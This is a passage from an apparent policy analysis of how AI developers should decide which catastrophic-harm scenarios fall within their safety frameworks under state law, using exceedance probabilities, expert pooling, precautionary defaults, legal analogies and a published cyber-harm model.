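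2. They divide the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They break the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.
3. They estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, mainly from incident data.
4. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve a given benchmark task. For each factor and task, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them.
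5. A computer fits distributions to these answers and combines them by Monte Carlo simulation.

Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the ransomware scenario, in two rounds with a discussion between them. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so the method required about 50 sets of estimates from each expert. That was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers prompted a language model to answer as five invented experts.

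The human experts' distribution for total yearly loss in the ransomware scenario was so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile. If it were lognormal, σ would exceed about 1.35, and the 95th percentile would be at least nine times the median. Scenario A's upper bound is ten times its median, so its width is realistic for an estimate of this kind. The simulated experts gave narrower distributions with thinner tails, and their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower than the human experts' estimates. An assessor who relied on the simulated experts would probably set the exceedance probability too low.

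These distributions still do not show whether an incident would exceed the statutory line, because they describe uncertainty about *expected yearly* damage and the line applies to a single incident. The methodology paper gives the example of being 90 percent confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion, which is the same dollar amount as the statutory line for property.

Other cybercrime figures have the same limitation. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that puts global cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also cite FBI figures for 2024, when 859,532 complaints reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 each. Neither source gives the chance that a single incident will cost more than $1 billion. The global estimate also isn't lognormal, since its upper end is twice the central figure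 and its lower end is a fifth of it. It is worth checking both ends before using the formula, because a lognormal curve fitted to the central figure and the upper end would have a lower end of $250 billion instead of $100 billion.

In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a long tail and that experts find it hard to allow for one when they estimate an average. They add that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. The methodology paper mentions a way to get it, called two-level Monte Carlo, which the researchers left out for simplicity. An assessor could use it for scenario A:

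1. Draw one possible median from the range that ignorance allows.
2. Simulate several thousand incidents with that median, letting only chance vary, and record the share with more than 50 casualties.
3. Repeat both steps many times with new medians.

The average of the recorded shares is the exceedance probability, and their range shows how far better evidence could move it.

### When experts disagree

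Suppose two experts study the same scenario, and one puts the exceedance probability at 2 percent and the other at 60 percent. With equal weights, the pooled probability is

(2 + 60) / 2 = 31 percent.

Murray and colleagues pooled their experts this way, choosing one at random for each run of the simulation and drawing every factor from that expert's answers. The result is right if each expert is equally likely to have the correct view of the problem. Neither expert believes the 31 percent figure, so the assessor should record both original answers beside it.

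Other pooling methods give lower probabilities. Taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds gives about 15 percent. Averaging the estimates before calculating the probability is also common, but it hides part of the disagreement. If both experts used scenario A's σ of 1.40, their answers correspond to medians of about 2.8 and 71 casualties. The geometric mean of these medians is about 14, and a lognormal estimate with that median and the same σ has an 18 percent chance of exceeding the line. With a trigger of 20 percent, the scenario is in scope if the assessor averages the probabilities and out of scope under either of the other methods. The framework should therefore name the pooling method as well as the trigger.

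An advantage of simple averaging is that one worried expert can still affect the result when the others are confident. If one member of a panel of nine says 60 percent and the other eight say zero, the average is 6.7 percent, which meets a 5 percent trigger. But a single careless answer can also bring a scenario into scope. In the ransomware study, one expert apparently ignored the no-AI figure and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task linked to one factor. Mistakes like these are a reason to ask experts to explain their answers and to let them revise after a discussion.

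Jackson and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts who are more confident. If the expert who said 2 percent got three times the weight of the other, the pooled figure would fall from 31 to 16.5 percent. The results of the ransomware study count against this. The researchers tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's, as they should if they recognise that they might be wrong. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Confidence seems to depend heavily on the person, so equal weights are safer unless the assessor has a record of each expert's past accuracy.

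### Do the probabilities claim too much precision?

There is no record of past incidents like scenario A that would show how often casualties passed 50, so a sceptic can fairly argue that "26 percent" makes a guess look like a measurement. Many specialists have similar doubts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on the state of the art. It also notes that nuclear and aerospace engineers can list their systems' failure modes far more completely than AI developers can. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from their nine models.

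The objection applies equally to the simpler rules. An assessor who leaves out scenario A because its median is 20 is relying on the claim that its probability of exceeding the line is below 50 percent. Describing the chance only in words doesn't help much either, because a developer that calls it "immaterial" has still judged its size, but in a way no one can check.

The exceedance probability is also less sensitive than the mean to changes in the upper bound. Lowering scenario A's upper bound from 200 to 180 reduces the probability only from 26 to 25 percent. Raising the bound to 400 increases the probability to 31 percent but doubles the mean to about 105 casualties. The probability changes less because it does not depend on how far the worst outcomes exceed 50.

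There is some evidence that experts can recognise a bad probability. In a test for the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with their explanations, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three false ones. The test involved only one reviewer in one field, and it could not show that the other nine figures were correct. A bigger problem is that experts can only review what a model contains. For simplicity, the researchers assigned zero probability to success by any route they had not listed, and a model built that way will tend to understate the risk.

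When an estimate is weak, it is more honest to report a range of probabilities than a single one. The assessor can find the range by varying the inputs over values that the evidence doesn't rule out. For scenario A, suppose the median could be anywhere from 10 to 40 casualties and the upper bound anywhere from 100 to 400. The exceedance probability is lowest, about 13 percent, with a median of 10 and a bound of 100, and highest, about 44 percent, with a median of 40 and a bound of 400.

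Mathematicians have developed more general methods for calculating with ranges of probability. The methodology paper does not adopt them, partly because they can require a lot of computing in large models. That isn't a problem here, since the range for scenario A takes two short calculations. Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks, which link uncertain factors in a diagram and update their probabilities as evidence arrives. They think the networks protect against false precision by using distributions. This protection works only if the assessor reports the distribution, because averaging it produces a single figure again.

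A developer can also sort probabilities into broad bands. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues describes a framework that places risks in bands and documents the assumptions behind each placement. With bands of 0.1 to 1 percent, 1 to 10 percent and above 10 percent, scenario D falls in the middle band and the other four scenarios in the top one. A developer using bands should put its trigger at the edge of a band. A trigger of 10 percent would settle all five scenarios, but a trigger of 5 percent would fall inside the middle band and leave D undecided, even though D's probability is only 1.5 percent.

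Scenario A's probability of exceeding the line is somewhere between 13 and 44 percent, so it is in scope if the trigger is 5 percent and out of scope if the trigger is 50 percent. A trigger of 25 percent falls inside the range, so the probability estimate straddles the trigger just as the casualty estimate straddled the statutory threshold. The framework then has to specify which end of the range counts, or what evidence the assessor must collect before deciding.

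## Precautionary defaults and when to seek more evidence

A precautionary default counts a scenario as in scope until stated evidence shows that it is not. Scenario A needs such a rule if its exceedance probability could be anywhere from 13 to 44 percent and the developer's trigger is 25 percent. Under the default, the developer includes Scenario A in its framework now and removes it later if better evidence justifies that.

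### What a default has to specify

A default needs a condition that starts it, a list of what the developer must do while it holds, and a description of the evidence that ends it. For example, the default could start when a scenario's 90 percent interval includes the statutory line, or when the assessor has no defensible interval. While it holds, the developer would set a capability threshold for the scenario and review it every six months. The default would end when an external study puts the probability of exceeding the line below 10 percent under every assumption consistent with the evidence.

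If any of these is vague, the company is back to deciding case by case. For example, if a default starts when uncertainty is "significant" and ends when the company is "satisfied", the company can start and end it whenever it wants.

For the five scenarios, this default gives the same first answer as the upper-bound rule. It includes A, B, C and E, whose intervals contain the threshold, and leaves out D. The two rules differ when a scenario has no interval. In a hypothetical sixth scenario, F, a model does something no model has done before, and every expert the assessor asks declines to give a range of casualties. F has no 95th percentile, median or mean to compare with 50, and no exceedance probability, so none of the earlier rules can classify it. An assessor working down a list of numbers may well leave it off. The default puts F in scope without requiring an estimate.

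Under the upper-bound rule, a scenario is removed only if its 95th percentile falls below the threshold. A precautionary default can also allow removal based on other evidence, such as a demonstration that the attack depends on equipment few people can get. Because the caution is built into the default, nobody has to inflate the estimate, the practice the court rejected in *Maine Lobstermen's*.

### A test score close to the cutoff

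American courts have had to decide what to do when an error range reaches a legal cutoff in cases about whether a prisoner can be executed. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disabilities, but it let the states decide who qualifies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026). Florida and Alabama both adopted a definition that requires an IQ of 70 or below, serious difficulties in everyday life (deficits in adaptive functioning), and onset before the age of 18.

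An IQ test has a standard error of measurement, from which psychologists calculate a range around the score. Florida's courts ignored that range and would not hear other evidence of disability unless the defendant had scored 70 or below. Hall, a prisoner on death row, had seven valid scores between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that a defendant whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be able to present more evidence, including testimony about adaptive functioning.

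The ruling gave Hall a further inquiry into whether he was disabled, in which he still had the burden of proof. A developer could similarly require the assessor to examine more evidence before excluding any scenario that straddles the threshold. This would be weaker than a precautionary default, because the assessor would still exclude a scenario if the further evidence was inconclusive, as it usually will be for scenarios like F.

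In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges cannot narrow the error range of an IQ test because of facts about the individual. Moore had a score of 74, with a range from 69 to 79. The Texas court had dismissed the lower end, partly because he might have been depressed when he took the test. Similarly, an assessor should not accept an interval of 2 to 200 casualties and then disregard everything above 50 because the local hospitals are good. If the hospitals matter, they belong in the estimate, where a reviewer can see how much difference they made.

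*Hall* did not specify how wide the range has to be, and Justice Samuel Alito has complained that this leaves lower courts guessing. The width can decide a case. On a test with a standard error of 3 points, a score of 75 has a 68 percent interval of 72 to 78 and a 95 percent interval of 69 to 81, and only the wider one reaches 70. The width also matters in scenario D, where the 90 percent interval ends at 40 casualties and the 95 percent interval at about 46, but the 99 percent interval runs to about 59. A default that applies when "the interval" includes the threshold therefore needs to state a percentage.

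### When there are several estimates

*Hall* also left open how courts should treat several IQ scores, an issue the Supreme Court took up in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Joseph Smith, sentenced to death in Alabama, had scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The examiner who recorded the 72 gave its range as 69 to 75. A federal trial judge called the case close, heard evidence about Smith's schooling and daily life, and found that he was intellectually disabled. The appeals court affirmed. The justices agreed to decide how courts may weigh the cumulative effect of several scores and heard argument in December 2025, but on May 21, 2026, they dismissed the case without deciding the question, which left the ruling in Smith's favour in place.

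Different ways of combining the five scores give these results:

| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Lower end of the range for the lowest score | 69 |
| Median | 74 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Highest score | 78 |

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the dismissal. She noted that all parties accepted no single formula is required, and that no expert in the trial court had combined the scores by any of the methods Alabama later proposed. The experts had considered the scores together with the other evidence and used their clinical judgment. She thought this holistic approach was consistent with *Hall*, *Moore* and professional practice, and that the Court had no record on which to base a choice between formulas.

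Alito dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch and in part by Chief Justice John Roberts. He would have let courts use any reasonably sound method, such as a composite score calculated from all the tests, the median, or an expert's judgment of where the scores cluster. He called it "flagrantly unsound" to rely on the lower end of the lowest score, as the appeals court appeared to have done in an earlier opinion. He gave the example of a pupil who takes a test every year and scores 71 once and far higher the other eleven times. Under that rule, a court could not reject the pupil's claim on the scores alone. He also objected that the lower courts had shown only that Smith's IQ *could* be 70 or below, when Smith had to prove that it was. Sotomayor did not defend the lowest-score rule either, and pointed out that the appeals court had since rejected it.

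The two justices disagreed about which way the scores were likely to err. Alito cited research suggesting that higher scores are more accurate, because tiredness, anxiety and lack of effort all lower a score. Sotomayor cited a professional association's argument that when all of a person's scores cluster far below the average of 100, the true score is likely to be even lower.

An assessor faces Alito's problem when several panels estimate the same scenario. Suppose the default applies if any panel's upper bound exceeds 50 casualties, and each panel has a 10 percent chance of giving such a bound for a scenario that doesn't warrant one. With five independent panels, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. A company that consults more panels therefore has to include more scenarios by mistake. It is better to combine the estimates first and apply the default to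 the result.

*Hall* notes that consistent scores from several tests are not conclusive, because the tests can share a flaw. If each of Smith's five scores had a standard error of 3 points and the errors were independent, the average would have a 95 percent interval of about 72 to 77, above the cutoff. If half the variance of each error came from a flaw shared by all five tests, the interval would run from about 70 to 79. Panels that read the same few papers about a model probably share errors too, and an assessor who treats their errors as independent will end a default too early.

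### "Cannot determine" as an answer

The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the costs of bills for Congress, to state whether the duties a bill would place on private companies would cost more than a threshold in any of their first five years. The threshold began at $100 million and rises with inflation, reaching $150 million by 2013. The CBO has a separate category for bills when it cannot determine whether the cost would exceed the threshold.

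CBO's *Private-Sector Mandates in Federal Legislation* gives the results for bills since the law took effect and for laws enacted from 2001 to 2011. The percentages cover only the bills and laws that contained such duties.

| CBO's finding on private-sector costs | Bills since enactment | Laws, 2001–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 25% | 26% |
| Below the threshold | 59% | 57% |
| Could not be determined | 16% | 17% |

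CBO thus gave no answer for about one law in six. When it cannot make an estimate, it has to explain why. According to a later CBO account of its work, the usual reason is that a federal agency has yet to write the regulations that will settle how many people a duty affects or how much they must do. Those regulations will supply the missing information, so Congress learns from the explanation what to wait for. An assessor who can't estimate scenario F should likewise name the missing fact.

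The effect of a "cannot determine" finding depends on who would pay. If the duty falls on state or local governments, the U.S. Code lets a member of Congress object to the bill as though the required cost statement had never been published, but the finding has no such effect unless someone raises the objection. If the duty falls on private companies, the same statute requires only a report of the finding and the reasons for it.

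A third category, "undetermined", is more honest than forcing scenario F above or below 50. But a developer's framework either addresses a scenario or doesn't, so the label alone isn't enough. If the framework lists F as undetermined and attaches no duties, the company has in effect left it out.

### Capability levels that developers could not rule out

Anthropic applied a default of this kind to a whole model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections. These include tighter security against theft of the model and measures to stop people using it to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explained that the company had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer clearly rule out the need, as it had for earlier models. Anthropic ruled out a need for the next level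 up, and left open the possibility of relaxing the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about its new product, ChatGPT Agent. It treated the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its threshold for "High" capability.

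Anthropic's decision has all the parts of a default. The company could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed, so it applied protections in the meantime and left a way to remove them. Both companies responded to this kind of uncertainty by adding safeguards, and still released their products.

However, these levels describe a model's capabilities, not casualties. Even if a model might help a novice make a weapon, an attack could harm 5 people or 5,000, depending also on the attacker, the target and the emergency response. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and note that capability thresholds implicitly reflect a company's tolerance for risk. A developer that relies on such a level to satisfy the state laws should record which scenarios the level is meant to cover and why a model below it would not materially contribute to more than 50 casualties.

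### The argument over precaution

The case for a default is that a wrong omission is worse than a wrong inclusion, because no later correction can undo the harm from an omission. Raman and colleagues argue on this ground for preventing severe harms instead of adding safeguards after they occur. Because evidence is scarce, they recommend thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and err on the side of safety.

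The developer can produce the evidence, because it has the model, the test results and the money for a study. Keeping unstudied scenarios in the framework gives the developer a reason to study them, at least when it believes the harm would be small, whereas it benefits from not investigating if they are left out.

Critics can answer that almost nothing can be ruled out. A company with a list of ten serious scenarios could easily think of ninety more that no one can estimate, and a default would put all hundred in its framework. If its safety team divides 1,000 hours evenly, each scenario gets 10 hours instead of 100. If a working mitigation takes 50 hours to design, the company goes from ten of them to none. An auditor who has to read a hundred entries may also miss the three that matter. On this view, a default can make people less safe, and its supporters tend to count the scenarios it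 catches but overlook the attention it takes from the others.

Supporters reply that being in scope requires assessment, not a ban. Under the state laws, the duties are to set thresholds, describe mitigations, review them and publish summaries. A heavier consequence would need a stronger justification. Raman and colleagues suggest, for example, that regulators could prohibit some uses of AI in fields such as health care and lending when the risk estimates are very uncertain. A default that only adds a scenario to a framework is much less demanding than such a prohibition.

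This reply is right about the law but doesn't fully meet the objection, which was about hours. A developer can meet more of it by giving default scenarios a shorter assessment. SB 53 permits tiered thresholds, and the entry for F might be a page that names what is unknown, who is responsible for finding out, and when the company will look again. With costs of 1 for a needless inclusion and 9 for a wrong omission, the cost formula gives a trigger of 10 percent. If the short entry costs only 0.2, the trigger falls to

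0.2 / (0.2 + 9) ≈ 2.2 percent.

But a page of text prevents less harm than a full set of mitigations. If it prevented only a fifth as much, the 9 would become 1.8 and the trigger would be back at 10 percent. Short entries are worthwhile only if they prevent more than their share of the harm, perhaps because someone at the company returns to them and notices a problem in time.

A precautionary default should therefore apply only to scenarios where someone can describe a plausible way for the model to contribute to harm on the statutory scale, even if nobody can put numbers on it. The words "foreseeable and material" support this limit, since a scenario nobody can describe is hard to call foreseeable. Without it, the default would bring back the any-chance reading of the statute.

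### What a better estimate is worth

Whether the assessor should commission a study before deciding on scenario A depends on how much the answer would save. Assume the same costs as before, 1 for wrongly including A and 9 for wrongly omitting it, and an exceedance probability of 25.6 percent. Including A is a mistake 74.4 percent of the time, so it costs 0.744 × 1 ≈ 0.74 on average, while omitting it costs 0.256 × 9 ≈ 2.30. Without a study, the developer should therefore include A.

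A perfect study would reveal whether the harm would exceed the threshold, so the developer would always make the right choice. This would cut the developer's average cost from mistakes from 0.74 to zero, so the study is worth 0.74. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information. If a needless inclusion costs $1 million, no study of scenario A is worth more than about $740,000. If a study would cost more than that, the developer should include the scenario without it.

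| Scenario | Exceedance probability | Better choice without a study | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26% | include | 0.74 |
| B | 87% | include | 0.13 |
| C | 21% | include | 0.79 |
| D | 1.5% | omit | 0.13 |
| E | 22% | include | 0.78 |

The value is highest, at 0.9, when the exceedance probability equals the 10 percent trigger. It is low for B and D because the developer already knows roughly what to do about them.

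The savings don't all go to the same people. A study of scenario A saves the developer needless work, so the developer has a reason to pay for it. A study of scenario D would occasionally reveal an incident that should have been included, which would mostly benefit the people that incident would have hurt. A developer that considered only its own costs and savings would never study D, so an auditor might ask for evidence about a few of the scenarios a company has left out.

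Real studies are worth less than perfect ones. If a study of A gave the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether the harm was above or below the line, it would be worth about 0.44. At 75 percent it would be worth nothing, because even after a result below the line, there would be about a 10.3 percent chance that the harm was above it. That is over the trigger, so the developer would include the scenario anyway. Before paying for any study, an assessor should ask what result would change the decision. If no result would, the study has no value for deciding scope, though it may still help in designing mitigations.

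Chance also limits how much a study is worth. The figure of 0.74 holds if all of A's spread comes from ignorance. If it all came from chance, the study would be worthless for this purpose. With half the variance from each source, the best possible study would reveal the true median but not the outcome, and would be worth about 0.22, less than a third as much.

The calculation also assumes that the answer arrives before the developer starts work on including the scenario. If half of that work is finished by then, perfect information saves only about 0.37. All these values assume that the incident happens. If the chance of that is 1 percent, A's overall probability of passing the line is 0.26 percent, omitting the scenario becomes the cheaper choice at these costs, and perfect information is worth only about 0.02.

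### Testing in two stages

A developer that does decide to look further needs to know when to stop. The international standard on checking whether products meet a specified limit recommends two rounds of measurement. In the version published by ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, which is numbered ISO 10576, the procedure is:

1. Measure the product and calculate an uncertainty interval. If the whole interval is within the limit, the product conforms. If the whole interval is beyond it, the product does not.
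2. If the interval includes the limit, and only then, measure again. Combine the two results and calculate a new interval.
3. Apply the same test to the new interval. If it still includes the limit, the result is inconclusive.

The second measurement can use a different method from the first. The laboratory may rely on the second result alone, but it should have a procedure for checking that the two results are consistent.

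A second round of testing makes a product just inside the limit more likely to pass, but it also slightly raises the chance of passing one just outside it. With a 95 percent interval, a product exactly on the limit has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a single test. If the laboratory ignores the first result whenever it is unclear, the product gets another 2.5 percent chance in the second round, for a total of about 4.9 percent. ISO offers a one-stage procedure for anyone who can't accept that increase. A third or fourth round would raise the chance again, so a framework should fix the number of studies in advance. Otherwise a company could keep commissioning studies until one produced the result it wanted.

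For scenario A, the first interval runs from 2 to 200 casualties and includes the threshold of 50, so the assessor would go on to a second stage. Suppose a new panel, working independently, gives a median of 12 with an interval just as wide in proportion. If all the spread is due to ignorance, the assessor can average the two estimates on the logarithmic scale. The combined median is about 15 and the upper bound about 79, still above the threshold. To clear the scenario with an interval that wide, the second panel would have needed a median below about 4.8. A second opinion of the same quality rarely settles a case like this, so a different kind of evidence would be more useful.

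Raman and colleagues relay a related proposal for testing models. A developer first runs a benchmark, a standard set of questions that is quick and cheap but not very accurate. If the score suggests that the model could be dangerous, experts test it at length. This saves money, but the second stage follows a worrying result, whereas in ISO's procedure it follows an unclear one. Experts therefore never examine a model whose abilities the benchmark misses. A developer using this approach should also send them models with borderline scores.

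ISO explicitly gives no rule for what to do after an inconclusive result. A laboratory can leave that decision to its customer, but a developer has to decide whether scenario A belongs in its framework. Under a precautionary default, scenario A stays in scope after the second stage, and the developer records what evidence would justify removing it.

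## How each rule changes which risks a framework must address

Depending on the rule, a developer's framework might have to address all five scenarios or none. The table applies each rule to the unadjusted severity estimates, so every result assumes that the incident happens.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exceedance probability* | *26%* | *87%* | *21%* | *1.5%* | *22%* |
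| *Mean* | *53* | *87* | *252* | *22* | *$750 million* |
| Lower bound (5th percentile) | out | out | out | out | out |
| Median | out | in | out | out | out |
| Mean, capped at the upper bound | out | in | in | out | out |
| 25% trigger | in | in | out | out | out |
| Mean | in | in | in | out | out |
| 10% trigger | in | in | in | out | in |
| Upper bound (95th percentile) | in | in | in | out | in |
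| Precautionary default | in | in | in | out | in |
| 1% trigger | in | in | in | in | in |

The default in the table is the version that starts when a 90 percent interval includes the line.

### The order in which scenarios come into scope

The scenarios, from highest to lowest exceedance probability, are B, A, E, C, and D. A percentile or trigger rule includes every scenario above a cutoff in that ranking, so lowering the trigger can add scenarios but never remove one. The lower-bound rule includes none of the scenarios, the median rule includes only B, and the upper-bound rule includes all but D.

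For these scenarios, small changes to the trigger matter only between 20 and 26 percent, where C, E and A drop out one after another as the trigger rises. Every trigger from 2 to 20 percent gives the same four scenarios, and every trigger from 27 to 86 percent gives B alone. A developer with sixty scenarios would have more of them near any trigger, but it could run the same check once it had chosen its own trigger.

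The mean rule includes C but leaves out E, so it doesn't follow the ranking. A developer using the mean would have no capability threshold for a property loss with more than a one-in-five chance of exceeding $1 billion.

B and D are the easy cases, because every rule except the lower bound includes B, and only the 1 percent trigger includes D. Whether a framework must address A, C and E, which have the three widest estimates, depends on the rule.

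If the table used yearly probabilities and each incident had a 1 percent chance of happening in a year, the yearly chance of crossing the statutory threshold would range from 0.015 percent for D to 0.87 percent for B. A 1 percent trigger would then exclude every incident in the table, though it includes them all now.

### Splitting and merging scenarios

The statutory definition refers to a "risk" and a "single incident", but it doesn't specify how to group possible incidents into scenarios. The assessor chooses the grouping, and that choice can change which risks a framework must address.

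Suppose scenario A covers incidents in two kinds of place. In 70 percent of cases the incident starts somewhere quiet, with a median of 10 casualties and a 3 percent chance of more than 50. In the other 30 percent it starts somewhere crowded, with a median of 100 and a 79 percent chance. Both parts are lognormal with a σ of 0.85. The overall exceedance probability is

0.70 × 3% + 0.30 × 79% ≈ 26%,

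the same as scenario A's. The overall mean is also the same, at 53, though the combined median is about 16 instead of 20.

| Rule | A as one scenario | Quiet places | Crowded places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 2, out | 2, out | 25, out |
| Median | 20, out | 10, out | 100, in |
| Mean | 53, in | 14, out | 144, in |
| Upper bound | 200, in | 40, out | 405, in |
| 10% trigger | 26%, in | 3%, out | 79%, in |
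| 1% trigger | 26%, in | 3%, in | 79%, in |

Under the median rule, splitting a scenario means the framework must address a dangerous kind of incident that the larger scenario obscured. Under the mean, the upper bound and the 10 percent trigger, splitting means the framework no longer has to address incidents in quiet places. This leaves out little of the risk, because crowded places account for about 92 percent of the chance of crossing the threshold, and the developer can concentrate its mitigations there.

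Merging has the opposite effect. If crowded places made up 5 percent of cases instead of 30, the combined exceedance probability would be about 7 percent. A 10 percent trigger would then exclude the whole scenario, including incidents in crowded places, which exceed the threshold about four times in five. With these figures, the same happens whenever crowded places make up less than about 9 percent of cases. A developer can therefore shorten its framework by describing its scenarios broadly.

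With a yearly trigger, a developer can take a scenario out of scope by splitting it into narrower ones. If scenario A's incident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the yearly chance of crossing the threshold is about 0.26 percent for the whole scenario, 0.24 percent for incidents in crowded places and 0.02 percent for incidents in quiet ones. With a trigger of 0.25 percent, the whole scenario is in scope but neither part is. A developer using a yearly trigger should therefore add up the probabilities of all the scenarios that depend on the same capability and compare the total with the trigger.

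Splitting scenarios also needs a limit. Otherwise, an assessor could define a scenario as "A, with more than 50 casualties", which has an exceedance probability of 100 percent and is in scope under every rule. Assessors should therefore divide scenarios only by facts that someone could know without knowing the number of casualties, such as the place, the attacker's resources or the safeguards in use.

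The parts must also be different kinds of incident. If all incidents are alike, and the 70 and 30 percent are the assessor's confidence in two theories about how bad they are, there is nothing to split. The assessor should keep one scenario at 26 percent and record that a good study could move that estimate to 3 or 79 percent.

### Yearly totals and single incidents in a published model

The cyber model of Anterola and colleagues is a real case in which the unit of harm matters more than the choice of statistic. They divide the $500 billion estimate of yearly cybercrime damage among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, the extra harm from AI is

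extra harm = q × N × P × H,

where N is the number of attempts a year without AI, q is the extra attempts that AI makes possible as a share of N, P is the chance that an extra attempt succeeds, and H is the damage from each success. For phishing, the calculation is 0.20 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion.

They run the model for an AI system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, and multiply the results by an exposure factor for each way of releasing it. The figures below are in billions of dollars a year.

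| Who can use the model | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Anyone, through a public online service | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| The same, with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| The developer's own staff | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

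With public access, the estimate is above $1 billion at both ends of the baseline's 90 percent interval, and with restricted access it is below $1 billion at both ends. For each access policy, a rule based on the median, the mean or either bound would therefore give the same answer. However, the interval reflects uncertainty only about the baseline, so this agreement is less solid than it looks. Anterola and colleagues describe their exposure factors as "uncited author priors" and say the result for restricted access is sensitive to calibration. At the central baseline, the restricted-access total would reach $1 billion if restrictions cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level, instead of the roughly 0.5 percent assumed in the model.

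The larger problem is that these figures are yearly totals, while the statutory threshold applies to a single incident, so Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion only as a reference for scale. About 73 percent of the $67.9 billion comes from high-volume attacks by less skilled criminals, such as phishing. No single attack of this kind causes losses close to $1 billion.

Their inputs do allow a rough calculation for single incidents. Only two of the ten kinds of attack have an assumed cost above $1 billion per success. They are disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and a strategic compromise on a national scale, at $10 billion. Together, the expected number of extra successes a year is

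0.02 × 60 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 12 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0026,

or about one every 380 years. The inputs that produce $67.9 billion of extra harm a year therefore give only about a 0.26 percent yearly chance that AI adds an incident above the line.

That figure is probably too low, because the model assigns the same damage to every success of a given kind. For attacks through software suppliers, it uses $500 million per success and about 0.35 extra successes a year. If the damage varied as widely as casualties do in scenario A, with the same average, about 12 percent of these attacks would cost more than $1 billion, which alone would raise the yearly chance of such a loss by about 4 percentage points. A developer with a yearly trigger of 1 percent would therefore include cyberattacks if it let the damage vary, but leave them out if it used the fixed amounts.

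Neither result is a forecast, because Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs to add up to $500 billion and want them replaced with incident data. The same inputs imply that about seven attacks a year would cost $3 billion or more even without help from AI. An auditor could check that figure against records of real incidents.

Restricting access also looks less effective when harm is measured per incident rather than per year. Under the model's assumptions, vetting removes 99.9 percent of the exposure from the least skilled attackers but only 91 percent from the most capable, who can pose as legitimate customers. The yearly total falls by 99.5 percent, but the chance of a successful attack on infrastructure or on a national scale, the kinds most likely to cross the statutory threshold, falls by only 91 percent. A developer that judged its access controls by the yearly total would therefore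 overestimate how much they reduce the risk the statute covers.

### From a casualty rule to a capability threshold

Developers mostly build their frameworks around what a model can do, and a test of a model doesn't produce a casualty figure. The casualty rule affects the framework indirectly:

1. The assessor applies the rule to the scenarios and lists those in scope.
2. For each one, the assessor works out what a model would have to be able to do to contribute materially to the harm.
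3. The developer chooses a test of that ability and the score at which stronger safeguards begin.
4. Testers compare each new model with that score. Nobody looks at the casualty estimate again until the developer reviews the scenario.

The rule can also determine how high the score is. Suppose more capable models would make scenario A's incident worse, and the assessor describes five capability levels, each with a σ of 1.40.

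| Capability level | Median | Mean | Upper bound | Chance of more than 50 casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11 | 40 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 27 | 100 | 13% |
| 3 | 20 | 53 | 200 | 26% |
| 4 | 40 | 107 | 400 | 44% |
| 5 | 80 | 213 | 800 | 63% |

Stronger safeguards would begin at level 2 under the upper bound or a 10 percent trigger, at level 3 under the mean, and only at level 5 under the median. If a published framework starts them at level 3, a reader can't tell which rule the developer used, or whether it used one.

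A capability score is also a proxy for only some kinds of harm. In Anterola and colleagues' model, public access to a system that never completes their simulated network attack causes an estimated $49.9 billion a year in extra harm. The estimate is $55.9 billion for a system that succeeds in two of ten attempts, as GPT-5.5 did, and $67.9 billion for one that succeeds in six, as Mythos Preview did. Tripling the success rate raises the total by only about a fifth, because phishing and similar attacks don't depend on that ability. The score is informative about ransomware and data theft against large companies, where the estimate rises from zero to $6 billion to $18 billion across these three systems. Anterola and colleagues justify their proposed trigger by the change from models that never completed the attack to models that sometimes do, not by these dollar figures.

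This is another reason to record which scenarios each threshold covers. If scenario E were a wave of email fraud, a threshold based on breaking into corporate networks would not cover it, no matter how strict the score was.

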